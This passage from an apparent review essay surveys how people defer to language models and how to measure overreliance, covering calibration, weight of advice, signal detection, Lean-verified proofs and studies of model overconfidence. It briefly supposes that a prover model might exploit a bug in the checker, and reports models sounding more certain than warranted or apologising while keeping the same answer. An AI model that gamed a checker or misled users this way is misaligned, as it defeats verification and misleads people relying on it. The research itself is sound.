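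The majority's accuracy falls to 90% even if only 50 of the 101 follow the model, because the model's answer then needs just one more vote to win. With 20 followers, the majority's accuracy is about 93%. Real groups have less accuracy to lose, because people who read the same books and newspapers already share some mistakes.

Evidence for this loss must concern people's errors, not just their opinions. Douven (2026), in *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, distinguishes weakly correlated errors, which make a group's combined judgment more accurate, from a spread of estimates. A good study would use questions with known answers and compare how often people make the same mistakes with and without a model. *Unanimously Bullish* (2026) cites a finding that stock trading in hard-to-assess companies became more one-sided after ChatGPT's launch. This finding doesn't show whether investors made more similar errors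 because they relied on the same models, or whether models helped them recognise the same truths.

Shared errors may also be harder to notice when they come from a model. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) describes AI as a single source that many people consult privately. If five colleagues reach the same conclusion after each asking the same model, their agreement is much weaker confirmation than it appears.

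### Checking a proof without understanding it

In mathematics, a reader can sometimes accept a model's result without having to trust the model. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. The company withdrew three of them the next day, as Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reported. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction that the other two depended on.

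About 45% of the manuscripts came with code in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. None of the three withdrawn papers did. Someone who runs the Lean check doesn't have to trust the author, human or machine. Mathematicians usually have to trust one another's work to some extent, because nobody can personally verify every result. Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) calls this a "trust bottleneck" and presents Lean as a way to relieve it.

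They do have to make sure that Lean has checked the right theorem. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a mathematics blog, gives the example of Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that no positive whole numbers satisfy *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ* when *n* is greater than 2. A two-line version in Lean looks correct but is false, because Lean counts zero as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean would reject any proof of that version. A true statement that is weaker than the one in the paper is more likely to mislead a reader, because Lean will accept a proof of it. OpenAI's release included Lean code for 290 results, but for about 38 of them the code didn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper presents a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, which had been open since 1960, but its Lean code proves only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI had never said that the code covered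 every main theorem.

Reading the statement can take expertise. The company Axiom has a machine-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, and stating the theorem takes about 5,600 lines of definitions. The blog's author had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked all the most difficult ones. Lean greatly reduces what people have to check, but someone still needs the skill to check the statement and its definitions.

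Checking a proof with Lean does much less for understanding than for justified belief. Anthropic's Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem is 13 million lines long, and the blog's author needed a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory to check it. A person who has read the statement and run the code has excellent grounds for believing the theorem. They may even have reflective justification for trusting Lean, if they understand how it works. But they don't learn from this why the theorem is true, or a method they could use on another problem.

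Lean is also a more independent check than another language model would be, since it applies fixed logical rules and isn't trained on the same text. Its independence isn't perfect, though. Lean has had a bug that undermined its guarantee of correctness, and a model trained to produce proofs that pass the check might learn to exploit another one. Such a bug could also affect everyone who relied on Lean.

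No program can check in this way that a painkiller is safe with a blood thinner. Somebody has to weigh the trial results, the doses and the patient's other illnesses. A patient who defers to a model therefore still needs pharmacists who can catch its mistakes, and those pharmacists may be using the same model.

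## How can authority overreach be measured?

To measure overreach, researchers need to know how often a model's answers are right, how reliable the wording makes them seem, and how confident people are in them. Overclaiming is apparent reliability minus accuracy, and over-granting is people's confidence minus accuracy. A poor estimate of accuracy therefore makes both results unreliable, even if the other two measurements are good.

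### How often is the model right?

A model's warranted authority depends on the user's accuracy as well as its own, so researchers should test both on the same questions. They should report the results by type of question, because a model with a good overall score can still do worse than the user in some subjects, as in the earlier example of subjects A and B.

A small test can't show that a model's error rate is low. A model that is wrong 45% of the time still has a 5% chance of getting five questions in a row right, so five right answers are only just enough to rule out an error rate that high with 95% confidence. Ruling out an error rate above 5% with the same confidence takes 59 right answers in a row. Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026) are developing a commercial test of AI skills, described in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, that has the same limitation. They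 check that a model can't pass each task by itself, but five failures in five attempts show only that its success rate is probably below 45%.

A model's performance can also change with details that shouldn't matter. In one of Peh and colleagues' tasks, the model left in a fault that a careful person would have removed. It did this in nine runs out of ten, but in only four out of ten after the researchers added six facts that had no bearing on the person's part of the task. They recommend measuring again whenever the model or the wording of a task changes.

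### How reliable does the answer sound?

Claimed authority is harder to measure because it depends on readers. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* showed participants a question and a model's answer with its explanation, but not the model's internal probabilities, and asked how likely the answer was to be right. Readers who know the subject will judge the content as well as the wording, so the researchers chose questions that most participants couldn't answer well themselves.

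In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, participants saw a hard geography question and only the opening of a reply, such as "I think it's…", and chose whether to rely on the model or look the answer up. This isolates the effect of the wording well, but people normally see the answer before deciding whether to trust it.

*Calibration error* summarises how far readers' confidence is from the model's accuracy. Researchers sort the answers into groups by the confidence that readers inferred, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight:

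calibration error = Σ (*n*ᵦ / *N*) × |confidenceᵦ − accuracyᵦ|

where *n*ᵦ is the number of answers in group *b* and *N* is the total. Suppose readers are 90% confident in 60 answers, of which 45 (75%) are right, and 60% confident in another 40, of which 26 (65%) are right. The calibration error is 0.6 × 15 + 0.4 × 5 = 11 percentage points.

The formula ignores the direction of each gap, so it can't show whether a model overclaims. In the example, the wording overclaims by 15 points in the larger group and underclaims by five in the smaller one. Keeping the signs gives a net overclaim of seven points (0.6 × 15 − 0.4 × 5). A study of overreach should report both the formula's result and the net figure, since a model that overclaimed by 20 points on half its answers and underclaimed by 20 on the rest would have a net overclaim of zero.

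Good calibration also doesn't guarantee that readers can tell which answers to trust. If a model is right 71% of the time and every answer sounds 71% certain, its calibration error is zero, but the wording doesn't help readers pick out the wrong answers. Researchers measure this separately with the *area under the curve* (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer inspired more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counted as half. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The 100 answers above score only 0.56.

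Researchers should calculate the AUC for each model separately. Suppose one model always states 90% confidence and is right 85% of the time, while another always states 60% confidence and is right 55% of the time. If researchers pool their answers, confidence will seem to predict accuracy, even though it only shows which model gave each answer. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) calculated the AUC separately for six models and found no useful signal in the stated confidence of five.

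A simpler measure is the share of strongly worded answers that are wrong, which *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* calls the overconfidence rate. It depends on people agreeing about which wording is strong, and the study's annotators agreed only moderately at best. The researchers also had to prompt the models to include phrases such as "I'm sure", because models seldom use them otherwise. Most answers just state the claim, and the study cites evidence that people rely on such plain answers even more than on emphatic ones. Counting words like "definitely" can therefore miss much of the authority that answers convey.

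### How much do people rely on it?

For numerical questions, researchers measure granted authority with the *weight of advice*:

weight of advice = (final estimate − initial estimate) / (advice − initial estimate)

Suppose someone guesses that 40% of patients get a certain side effect, sees a model's estimate of 80%, and settles on 70%. They moved 30 of the 40 points toward the model's estimate, so the weight they gave its advice is 0.75. A weight of 0 means they ignored the advice, and 1 means they adopted it completely.

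A high weight isn't necessarily too high. Bailey, Leon and colleagues (2022), in *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making*, treat 0.5 as the rational weight, though people typically give advice about 0.3. But 0.5 is best only if the person and the adviser are about equally accurate. If neither leans systematically high or low and their errors are independent, the weight that minimises the average squared error is

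*σ*ᵤ² / (*σ*ᵤ² + *σ*ₘ²),

where *σ*ᵤ and *σ*ₘ are the typical sizes of the user's and the model's errors. If the user's errors are typically twice as large as the model's, the best weight is 4/5, or 0.8, and a user with a weight of 0.75 is granting slightly too little authority.

An average weight can also be misleading. Love, Gronau and colleagues (2024) point out in *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* that a person who ignores the advice 70% of the time and adopts it completely the other 30% has the same average weight, 0.3, as a person who always moves 30% of the way towards it. They therefore recommend plotting the individual weights. They also explain that researchers measure behaviour instead of just asking people how much they trust a machine because some earlier studies found large differences between reported trust and behaviour.

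Researchers can record a person's initial answer to a multiple-choice question, show them the model's answer and see whether they switch. Suppose a user and a model each answer 100 questions. Both are right on 48, only the model is right on 32, only the user is right on 12, and both give the same wrong answer on the other 8. After seeing the model's answers, the user switches in 24 of the 32 cases where switching corrects an error and in 6 of the 12 where it introduces one.

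| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the model | (48 + 8 + 24 + 6) / 100 | 86% |
| Switching when the two disagree | (24 + 6) / 44 | 68% |
| Switching to correct advice | 24 / 32 | 75% |
| Switching to wrong advice | 6 / 12 | 50% |
| Final accuracy | (48 + 24 + 6) / 100 | 78% |

Agreement overstates deference, because in 56 of the 86 cases the user had already chosen the model's answer. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) and *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) instead measure how often users switch to correct advice and how often they *keep* a correct answer when the advice is wrong (here, also 50%). *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) also divides the rate of switching to correct advice by the rate of switching to wrong advice, which gives 1.5 in this example. This ratio is hard to interpret alone, since someone who switches to correct advice 3% of the time and to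 wrong advice 2% of the time has the same ratio but hardly relies on the model.

### Separating judgment from a habit of saying yes

Two people may accept the same number of wrong answers, one because they can't tell right answers from wrong ones, and the other because they accept anything that isn't clearly wrong, even though they can tell the two apart fairly well. *Signal detection theory* measures the ability to tell answers apart as *discrimination* (*d*′) and the readiness to accept them as the *criterion* (*c*). *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies the theory to people who watch for inaccurate and unfair outputs from AI systems.

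Suppose that 80 of a model's 100 answers are right. A user accepts 76 of those and also accepts 15 of the 20 wrong ones. The *hit rate*, *H*, is 76/80 or 0.95, and the *false-alarm rate*, *F*, is 15/20 or 0.75. Then

*d*′ = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*) = 1.64 − 0.67 ≈ 0.97

*c* = −½ [*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)] = −½ (1.64 + 0.67) ≈ −1.16

where *z* converts a proportion into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, in standard deviations. A *d*′ of 0 would mean that the user couldn't tell right answers from wrong ones at all, so 0.97 shows a moderate ability. A criterion of 0 would mean no lean either way, and −1.16 is a strong lean towards accepting.

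A user who accepts three-quarters of a model's wrong answers can still score higher than a more sceptical user. Suppose the model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly, and the user accepts 76 of the right answers and 15 of the wrong ones. If the user is right 60% of the time alone, including on the nine questions where they reject the model's answer, they will get about 81 right (76 + 5.4). They would get 80 by accepting everything and 60 by ignoring the model. A user who is equally good at telling right answers from wrong ones, but has no bias towards accepting, would accept only about 55 of the right answers and six of the wrong ones. They would score about 78, less than if they had accepted everything.

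The best criterion depends on how common errors are and what each kind of mistake costs. *Affective Bias Through the Lens of Signal Detection Theory* gives the standard formula, *c* = ln *β* / *d*′. In this case,

*β* = (share of wrong answers / share of right answers) × (gain from rejecting a wrong answer / gain from accepting a right one).

Rejecting a wrong answer gives the user a 60% chance of being right instead of none, a gain of 0.6. Accepting a right answer gives them a 100% chance instead of 60%, a gain of 0.4. So *β* is (0.2/0.8) × (0.6/0.4), or 0.375, and the best criterion is about −1.01. With their actual criterion of −1.16, the user loses less than a tenth of a right answer over 100 questions.

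The same behaviour can be a serious mistake when errors do more harm. Suppose that whenever the user rejects an answer, they call a pharmacist who is always right, and that accepting a wrong answer is ten times as bad as having to call. The user's 15 wrong acceptances and nine calls are then as bad as 159 calls. Calling about all 100 answers would be better, and the best criterion, now about +0.84, would reduce the total to the equivalent of about 88 calls. A study that reports only how often people accept wrong answers therefore can't show whether they were irrational.

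Estimating these figures also takes a lot of data. Even with 100 answers, the 95% confidence interval for this user's *d*′ is roughly 0.2 to 1.7. A participant who sees only two wrong answers may accept both, and the formula then gives an infinite value. Peh and colleagues use a standard correction that adds one half to each count of accepted answers and one to each total, which would turn two out of two into 2.5/3, or 83%.

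Studies also differ in what they count as a hit and which cases they include. Peh and colleagues count a hit when someone catches an error. For the user above, this leaves *d*′ the same but changes the criterion from −1.16 to +1.16. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) includes only cases where the person initially disagreed with the AI, since accepting an answer one already believed isn't deference. By that method, the user in the table has a hit rate of 75% and a false-alarm rate of 50%, which give a *d*′ of 0.67 and a criterion of −0.34.

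### Comparing people with the best available policy

Many studies define overreliance as accepting wrong advice and underreliance as rejecting correct advice, as does *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of such studies. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, object that studies using these definitions judge people by whether the advice turned out to be right, not by what a sensible person would have done with the information available. A person who follows a source that is right 95% of the time will sometimes accept a wrong answer, but that doesn't mean they should have relied on it less.

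Guo and colleagues instead define reliance as how often a person follows the AI when it disagrees with them. A person overrelies on the AI when they follow it more often than an ideally rational person with the same information would. To measure how much overreliance lowers performance, they calculate two scores. The *baseline* is the score from always following the person or always following the AI, whichever does better overall. The *benchmark* is the score from choosing between them case by case, as well as the available information allows.

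The user in the table got 78 questions right. Suppose that 28 of the 44 disagreements concern common drugs, where the model is right 26 times and the user twice. The other 16 concern rare drugs, where the model is right six times and the user ten times. Always following the model would give the baseline score of 80. Following it only on common drugs would give the benchmark score of 84 (48 + 26 + 10).

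The user slightly overrelied on the model, following it in 30 disagreements when the best policy follows it in 28. Someone who followed the model 30 times and chose those cases as well as possible would have averaged 83.5 correct answers. The user therefore lost half an answer by following the model too often and 5.5 by following it on the wrong questions, so telling this user to trust the model less would hardly help. Guo and colleagues found a similar pattern when they reanalysed an experiment with law-school admission questions.

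The result depends heavily on what we assume the user knew. If the user could not have known that the model was weaker on rare drugs, the best policy was to follow it in all 44 disagreements. The user followed it in only 30, so by that standard they relied on it too little. Researchers therefore have to decide what information the ideal user gets, and they should give participants the same information.

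The benchmark can also be too high. If each question appears only once, a benchmark calculated from the results will pick the right source every time, which no real person could do. Guo and colleagues treat that score as an upper limit. They get a lower limit by grouping similar questions, finding the best choice for each group and testing those choices on held-out data. In an experiment on fake hotel reviews, the AI was so much better than the participants that the ideal policy scored barely higher than always following the AI. Such an experiment can't show much about whether people know when to defer.

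### Woodruff and Hewitt's triangulation

The measures so far concern the outcomes of relying on a model. In *Epistemic Agency in the Age of Large Language Models*, Woodruff and Hewitt focus more on how people think while using one. They propose measuring epistemic agency by *triangulation*, which means comparing different kinds of evidence to see whether they agree. The three kinds are explainable AI (methods for showing why a system gave an output), discourse analysis (the close study of what people say and write), and tests of rational thinking.

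For the painkiller question, researchers might check whether the user could see what the answer was based on, asked for reasons or raised objections, and usually gives proper weight to evidence. A user who did well on all three would have shown good epistemic agency even if the answer was wrong.

Woodruff and Hewitt present this as an untested conceptual framework, but other researchers have tested similar ideas separately. Berger and colleagues compared 16 conditions in which an AI system explained its judgments and found no clear overall change in people's discrimination or criterion. The systems were mostly review classifiers, not chatbots. Shen and Tamkin's study of how programmers used an assistant, discussed earlier, comes close to discourse analysis.

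*Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* studies reliance alongside *base-rate neglect*, the reasoning error of giving too little weight to how common something is. *Knowing About Knowing* measures self-assessment by subtracting the number of questions people got right from the number they thought they got right. People who overrate themselves might reject good advice, which could help explain why some rely too little on AI.

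Even if the three kinds of evidence agreed, they wouldn't measure overreach, because none of them includes the model's accuracy. A user who asks thoughtful questions may still be 99% confident in a model that is right 75% of the time, while someone who carelessly copies every answer may not be granting the model too much authority if it is right 99% of the time. Combining the evidence could help explain why people grant models too much authority, but researchers would still need the correct answers to establish that people do so.

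### An experiment that could refute the concern

An experiment can test whether a model's authoritative manner leads people to defer too much. If it does, changing only the manner should change what people do, and those shown the authoritative manner should do worse than they could have.

Researchers would start with a few hundred real questions that ordinary people know something about, and a model that answers about 80% of them correctly. They would write two versions of each answer, with the same conclusion, the same reasons and nearly the same length. One version would be plain, and the other would have authority cues, such as emphatic wording, technical phrasing and a label calling the model an expert system. They would randomly assign each participant to see either only the plain answers or only the answers with authority cues.

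It is hard to change how confident an answer sounds without also changing its content. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* varied confidence by telling the model to say that it was sure, somewhat sure or not sure. In an example about two colliding carts, the unsure version also added a reason for doubt, that the carts might not move in the same direction. Readers may have responded to this argument and not just the tone. The study avoided this problem in its shortest answers, which contained only the conclusion and a phrase such as "I am not sure". To avoid it in longer answers, people would have to write or closely check each version.

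Researchers would tell half the participants in each group that 20 of every 100 answers are wrong, let them practise with feedback, and then ask how many of the next 100 they expect to be wrong. Someone who says five has misunderstood the error rate, which is a different problem from being swayed by tone. For those who understand it, the tone adds no information, because they already know how reliable the model is overall and the tone is the same in every answer they see.

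Participants would give their own answer and their confidence in it, see the model's answer, then give a final answer and confidence. They would earn money for right answers and lose some for wrong ones, and they could pay a small fee to check. Researchers would use data from a separate group to work out the best policy based only on what participants know, such as the subject, their own confidence and the error rate.

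The results would count against the concern if people who knew the error rate relied on both versions equally and scored close to the best policy. Researchers need to define "equally" in advance, because a small study could easily miss a real difference. Suppose people who start with the right answer abandon it about half the time when the model is wrong, and the researchers want to rule out a difference of more than five percentage points between the versions. If there is really no difference, they need about 1,700 such decisions per group for an 80% chance of ruling out one that large. A participant who answers 40 questions sees eight wrong answers from the model and starts out right on about five of those questions, so each group needs about 360 people. It probably needs more, because one person's decisions tend to resemble each other.

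Other results would support narrower versions of the concern. If the authority cues increased reliance only among people who didn't know the error rate, those people would seem to be using tone as a substitute for a track record. That is reasonable with human speakers, and telling people the error rate might fix it. If the cues also increased reliance among people who knew the error rate, that would be strong evidence that tone leads people to give the model too much authority. If the cues made no difference but people still relied on the model more than the best policy would, something else, such as the effort of checking, must be responsible.

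### What could make the results misleading

The error rate in an experiment is often artificial. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* chose questions to cover the range of the models' confidence, which left the models only 50% to 63% accurate. This is a good way to test whether people notice uncertainty, but it exaggerates how much they overestimate models in daily life. Someone used to a model that is right 85% of the time may expect the same in an experiment. If the model is right on only 55% of the chosen questions, that person will seem to overestimate it by 30 percentage points.

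Planting errors creates a similar problem, because a planted error may clash with the rest of the text and be easier to notice than a natural one, which often comes with reasons that seem to support it. When Peh and colleagues told a model to state a falsehood about a candidate's materials, it refused all five times, so they had a program insert errors into its drafts. Researchers can use the model's own mistakes instead, but a model that is wrong 3% of the time makes only about one mistake in 40 questions, so they have to recruit many more people or use an unusual selection of questions.

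People may also behave differently when little depends on the answer. Someone who gets the same pay for right and wrong geography answers has no financial reason to look anything up, so their reliance on a model is weak evidence of how they would treat its advice about a painkiller. Bonuses for accuracy help, but no ethical experiment can make mistakes as harmful as they are in medicine. Researchers could partly address this by varying the bonus. If people check much more when it rises from 10 pence to £1, low-stakes studies probably overstate how much people defer when the stakes are high.

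A language model's single answers may be a poor guide to how it influences people in conversation. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations but neither changes* (2026), a model asked directly about a donation decision gave the full £97 to charity in all 20 queries. But people who discussed the decision with the model didn't donate significantly different amounts from people who talked to a human adviser or got no advice. The experiment above also has the weakness of relying on single answers, since its participants can't ask follow-up questions. A version with live conversations would be more realistic but less controlled, because the model would respond differently to each person.

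Researchers often use AI to grade the answers. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, AI and human graders agreed on 97% of a set of short answers. That level of agreement is good enough for grading a model that is right 63% of the time, but not for a very accurate one. Suppose a model gets 970 of 1,000 questions right and a grader is wrong 3% of the time. The grader will mark about 29 right answers as wrong and one wrong answer as right, so the model's error rate will look like nearly 6% instead of 3%. Half of the answers marked wrong will be right, and people who sensibly accepted them will be counted in the study as overrelying.

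An AI grader's mistakes may also be systematic. Peh and colleagues cite evidence that language models favour text they generated, and recommend using a grader from a different model family. This reduces the bias, but two models from different companies can still make the same mistake about a drug. In the example, an expert could find nearly all the grading errors by checking only the 58 or so answers marked wrong.

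## Do language models claim more authority than they have?

Language models often sound more reliable than they are, especially on hard questions. The evidence for this is mostly indirect, because few studies compare how confident a model's answers sound with how many of them are right. Researchers have more often compared the wording with the model's internal confidence, the data the model had to work from, or human writing. They have also studied how models respond when users object, which can reveal a different failure. A model that overclaims in its first answer may still drop a correct claim for no good reason.

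### Calibrated confidence, overconfident wording

A model's internal confidence can be accurate even if its wording doesn't reflect it. *The Polite Liar* (DeVilling, 2025) describes a model that answers 50 trivia questions with 70% confidence and gets 35 right. Its confidence is perfectly calibrated, but if every reply reads "The answer is X", readers have no warning that 15 of the 50 are wrong. If they take such a reply to convey 95% certainty, the model overclaims by 25 points. If the model words its 90% answers and its 70% answers the same way, even readers who know its overall record can't tell which ones need more checking.

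DeVilling recommends matching wording to confidence, with plain statements above 90%, a qualifier between 60% and 80%, and open doubt below 60%. This seems sensible, but DeVilling goes too far in crediting only a weather forecaster who says "It might rain" when unsure, and not one whose 60% forecasts of rain come true 60% of the time, with respecting the listener's need to know about uncertainty. The forecaster who gives a percentage tells listeners more, since "might" could mean 20% or 60%.

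DeVilling's paper is conceptual and contains no measurements. Ghafouri and colleagues had already reported in 2024 that models often used assertive wording when their internal certainty was low. They scored the wording with a version of GPT-4o they trained for the purpose. They noted that the mismatch is a serious problem only if people perceive assertiveness in the same way.

*Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (Gani, Meskin and colleagues, 2026) tested seven open models, most of which write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. Another model scored how decisive each step of the reasoning sounded, from 0 to 1, using examples based on how people interpret hedges. One of the seven, QwQ-32B, solved 87% of a set of competition mathematics problems but only 11% of the questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions. Its average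 decisiveness fell only from 0.75 to 0.55, so it sounded a little too cautious about the mathematics and far too sure about the expert questions.

That comparison exaggerates the overclaiming, because a solution can contain many correct steps and still end in a wrong answer. But it does suggest that the model's wording adjusts too little to the question's difficulty. Gani and colleagues mainly studied whether the wording matched internal confidence, and found that it matched poorly. Training a model to reason didn't by itself improve the match. The size of the mismatch is uncertain, though, because it depends on how internal confidence is estimated. For QwQ-32B on the expert questions, three methods gave average estimates of 0.61, 0.70 and 0.82.

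Newer models also give most of their wrong answers without warning, as Kelly and colleagues' test of easy tasks showed. This doesn't necessarily mean they overclaim. The best of them, GPT-6.2 Astra, was right so often that someone who treated its plain answers as 95% certain would be slightly too cautious overall. But it does overclaim on the particular tasks it repeatedly fails.

### Claims that go beyond the evidence

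Researchers can also give a model limited evidence and see whether it claims more than the evidence supports. Mazzaccara, Bertolazzi and Bernardi (2026), in *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence*, did this with simple puzzles. For example, a pencil is in the red, white or blue box, and it isn't in the white one. Is it in the blue box? The right answer is that it might be.

Qwen3-4B, a small model, was tested on 300 open puzzles, which have no definite answer, and 150 puzzles that have one. When it answered in ordinary words, it wrongly sounded certain in 14% of the open puzzles. When it could say "I don't know", it committed to an answer in 27% of them. When it had to rate its confidence from 1 to 5, it gave a 5 in 80% of them. A researcher could therefore find slight or extreme overconfidence in the same model, depending on how they asked. The ratings may be the least trustworthy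 of the three measures, because the model had to rate its confidence in an answer without first stating that answer.

Mazzaccara and colleagues also looked for the cause inside the model. They found 20 features, or patterns of internal activity, that pushed it towards words such as "might" and "could". Strengthening these features corrected 32 of the 34 wrongly certain answers they examined. Suppressing them removed the doubt from answers that had been properly uncertain. Suppressing the features most associated with certainty had no effect. They concluded that certainty is the model's default and that doubt has to override it, so the model sounds too sure whenever the override is too weak. This is good evidence about one small model with its reasoning switched off, but larger models may work differently.

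The audit of students' sensor data by Zhu and colleagues used more realistic material. It covered days when one of 432 students was unusually inactive, slept unusually little or reported an unusually low mood. Three fairly small models, from the Llama, Qwen and GPT families, wrote 14,922 explanations of these days. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, then compared each explanation with the available data and answered 16 yes-or-no questions about overreach. The score is the share answered "yes".

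| Type of overreach | Example | Average share of items marked |
|---|---|---|
| Cause (3 items) | Naming a cause that the data don't support | 0.30–0.39 |
| Confidence (3 items) | Presenting speculation as clear or established | 0.23–0.26 |
| Diagnosis (3 items) | Inferring a state of mind, such as distress | 0.17–0.22 |
| Missing context (3 items) | Treating missing data as a sign that nothing happened | 0.02–0.04 |
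| Timing (4 items) | Blaming an event that happened later | About 0 |

The ranges cover three collections of student records. The confidence figures give the average share of the three confidence items that an explanation failed, not the share of explanations that were overconfident. An average of 0.25 could mean that a quarter of the explanations failed all three items, or that three-quarters failed one each. The average explanation failed two or three of the full set of 16 items.

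These results came from a prompt that asked what "may have contributed" to the unusual day, which invites some speculation. A stricter prompt told the models to use only the listed evidence, acknowledge gaps, separate observations from interpretations and hedge when the evidence was weak. It lowered the average overreach score by 37% to 42%, but the effect varied by model. The score fell by about 60% for GPT-5-nano but only 6% to 18% for the Qwen model. For the Llama model, it fell by 23% to 46% overall but rose in a few conditions where it had started very low. The stricter prompt reduced unsupported causes and diagnoses more consistently than it reduced overconfidence.

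A hedged claim can still go beyond the evidence. As Zhu and colleagues point out, if the data contain nothing about stress, "this may suggest stress" is an unsupported interpretation. The hedge reduces overclaiming because it lowers the reader's expectations, but it gives the reader no reason to consider stress at all.

More data did not reliably solve the problem either. In one collection, the score stayed at about 0.17 when the models also received information about phone use, conversations, classes and deadlines. A deadline makes stress a more plausible explanation, but it doesn't show that the student was stressed. In another collection, a record listed 25.67 hours of sleep for a day that the researchers' method had flagged as a poor night. The obvious explanation is a data error, but GPT-5-nano suggested other causes, and the judge marked six of the 16 items.

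The audit can't show how many explanations were wrong, because nobody knew why the students had slept badly or stayed in. The automated judge's accuracy is also unclear. Two researchers independently checked 100 explanations and agreed 75% of the time on whether there was any overreach, but that figure measures their agreement with each other, not with the judge.

### Flourishes and empty hedges

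*Saying More Than They Know* (Bakhshi, 2026) compared 225 argumentative essays on similar topics. Human experts wrote 75 of them, human non-experts wrote 75, and four models (GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-V3.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) wrote the other 75. The premise was that a writer's rhetorical flourishes should be in proportion to the evidence behind them.

Bakhshi distinguishes two kinds of hedge. A genuine one connects a claim to its evidence or indicates how likely it is, as in "judging by the biopsy results, the tumour may respond". An empty one sounds cautious without saying what is uncertain or why, as in "deeply nuanced" or "it depends on how one defines causation". Bakhshi combines the two with rhetorical devices in a measure called *form-meaning divergence*:

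divergence = (*r* × *h*) / (*g* + 1)

where *r* is the number of rhetorical devices per sentence, *h* the number of empty hedges and *g* the number of genuine ones. For example, an essay of 100 sentences with 20 rhetorical devices, ten empty hedges and 25 genuine ones scores (0.2 × 0.1) / 1.25 = 0.016.

The models' essays averaged 0.017, compared with 0.012 for non-experts and 0.009 for experts. The difference between models and experts is 0.68 standard deviations (the effect size). If the scores followed a bell curve, a random essay by a model would score higher than a random essay by an expert about 68% of the time. Against non-experts, the effect size is 0.30, and the model's essay would score higher about 58% of the time. The groups therefore overlap a great deal, and a high score doesn't show that a model wrote the essay.

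Most of the difference comes from empty hedges, which were about twice as common in the models' essays as in those by experts or non-experts. The models used genuine hedges nearly as often as experts did and more often than non-experts. They wrote about twice as many three-part lists as experts but fewer than half as many rhetorical questions.

Bakhshi measured only the essays' wording, so the study can't show that any claim in them was false, and an essay full of errors could score zero. Even blatant overclaiming can go undetected. One of Bakhshi's examples of an overstated claim says that sleep deprivation "without question" ruins attention and memory. That sentence contains no empty hedges, so *h* is zero, and an essay made up entirely of such sentences would have a divergence of zero. Genuine hedges also have little effect on the score. In the essay that scored 0.016, doubling the genuine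 hedges would lower the score only to about 0.013, whereas halving the empty ones would lower it to 0.008.

The comparison with human writers is also imperfect. The experts' essays came from publications such as *Aeon* and *The New Yorker*, while the models followed a standard prompt that told them to acknowledge a counterargument and "engage honestly with uncertainty". Bakhshi thinks this instruction probably reduced the models' empty hedging, but it could just as well have encouraged it. A model labelled the essays, and Bakhshi didn't formally check its labels against human coders' labels. No readers took part, so it isn't clear whether "deeply nuanced" makes a writer seem more or less authoritative. The study is better evidence that models have a recognisable style than that they overclaim.

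### When a user objects

Models seem to favour their own answers. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues had models rate their confidence in each of the four options of multiple-choice questions. Only one option can be right, so the four ratings should add up to 100%. They added up to roughly 135% to 243%, depending on the method, when the conversation presented the options as the user's answers, and to roughly 198% to 315% when it presented them as the model's own. Models might therefore be expected to defend their answers when users object.

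Alnasser and colleagues studied what happens. They wrote 210 questions about health, law, finance, politics, religion, science and history, some asking for a fact, some for an explanation and some for advice. Fourteen models answered them, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and several much smaller ones. The researchers then challenged each answer in one of six ways:

- **Factual correction:** "That's completely false."
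- **Evidence:** "That's baseless."
- **Competence:** "Your reasoning is flawed."
- **Established knowledge:** "That contradicts standard interpretations."
- **Role:** "You're not qualified to advise on this."
- **Accountability:** "That advice could cause real harm."

The researchers used the last two challenges only for advice, since nobody would object, for instance, that a model isn't qualified to give the atomic number of oxygen. Each challenge came in a mild, a medium and a strong version. This produced 2,310 scenarios and, with 14 models, 32,340 replies. An automated grader labelled four aspects, or layers, of each reply.

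| Layer | Possible labels | Main results |
|---|---|---|
| The claim | Kept, softened, dropped or replaced | 65% kept, 18% softened, 15% dropped, 1.5% replaced |
| Authority | Kept by the model, passed to an outside expert or source, or yielded to the user | 75% kept by the model |
| Social manner | Validating the user, neutral or pushing back | 85% validating, 2% pushing back |
| Support | Bare assertion, reasoning, a vague appeal to authority, or a named source | 56% reasoning, 12% a named source |

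The models usually sounded as if they agreed with the user but kept their original claim. When a user said that one model's date for the fall of the Berlin Wall didn't seem correct, the model replied that the user was right, repeated the same date and apologised for the error. About a third of all replies contained an apology, and 59% of those kept the original claim unchanged. Replies without an apology kept it 68% of the time, so an apology is only weak evidence that the answer has changed. A user who takes an apology as a sign of a correction may trust the answer more, even if the model has only repeated it.

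Models deferred to someone else's authority mainly when giving advice. They did so in 57% of replies giving health advice, 49% giving legal advice and 33% giving financial advice, often by recommending a doctor, lawyer or financial adviser. They did so in about 14% of replies giving advice on politics or religion, where there is no obvious professional to recommend, and in 6% of replies to factual questions.

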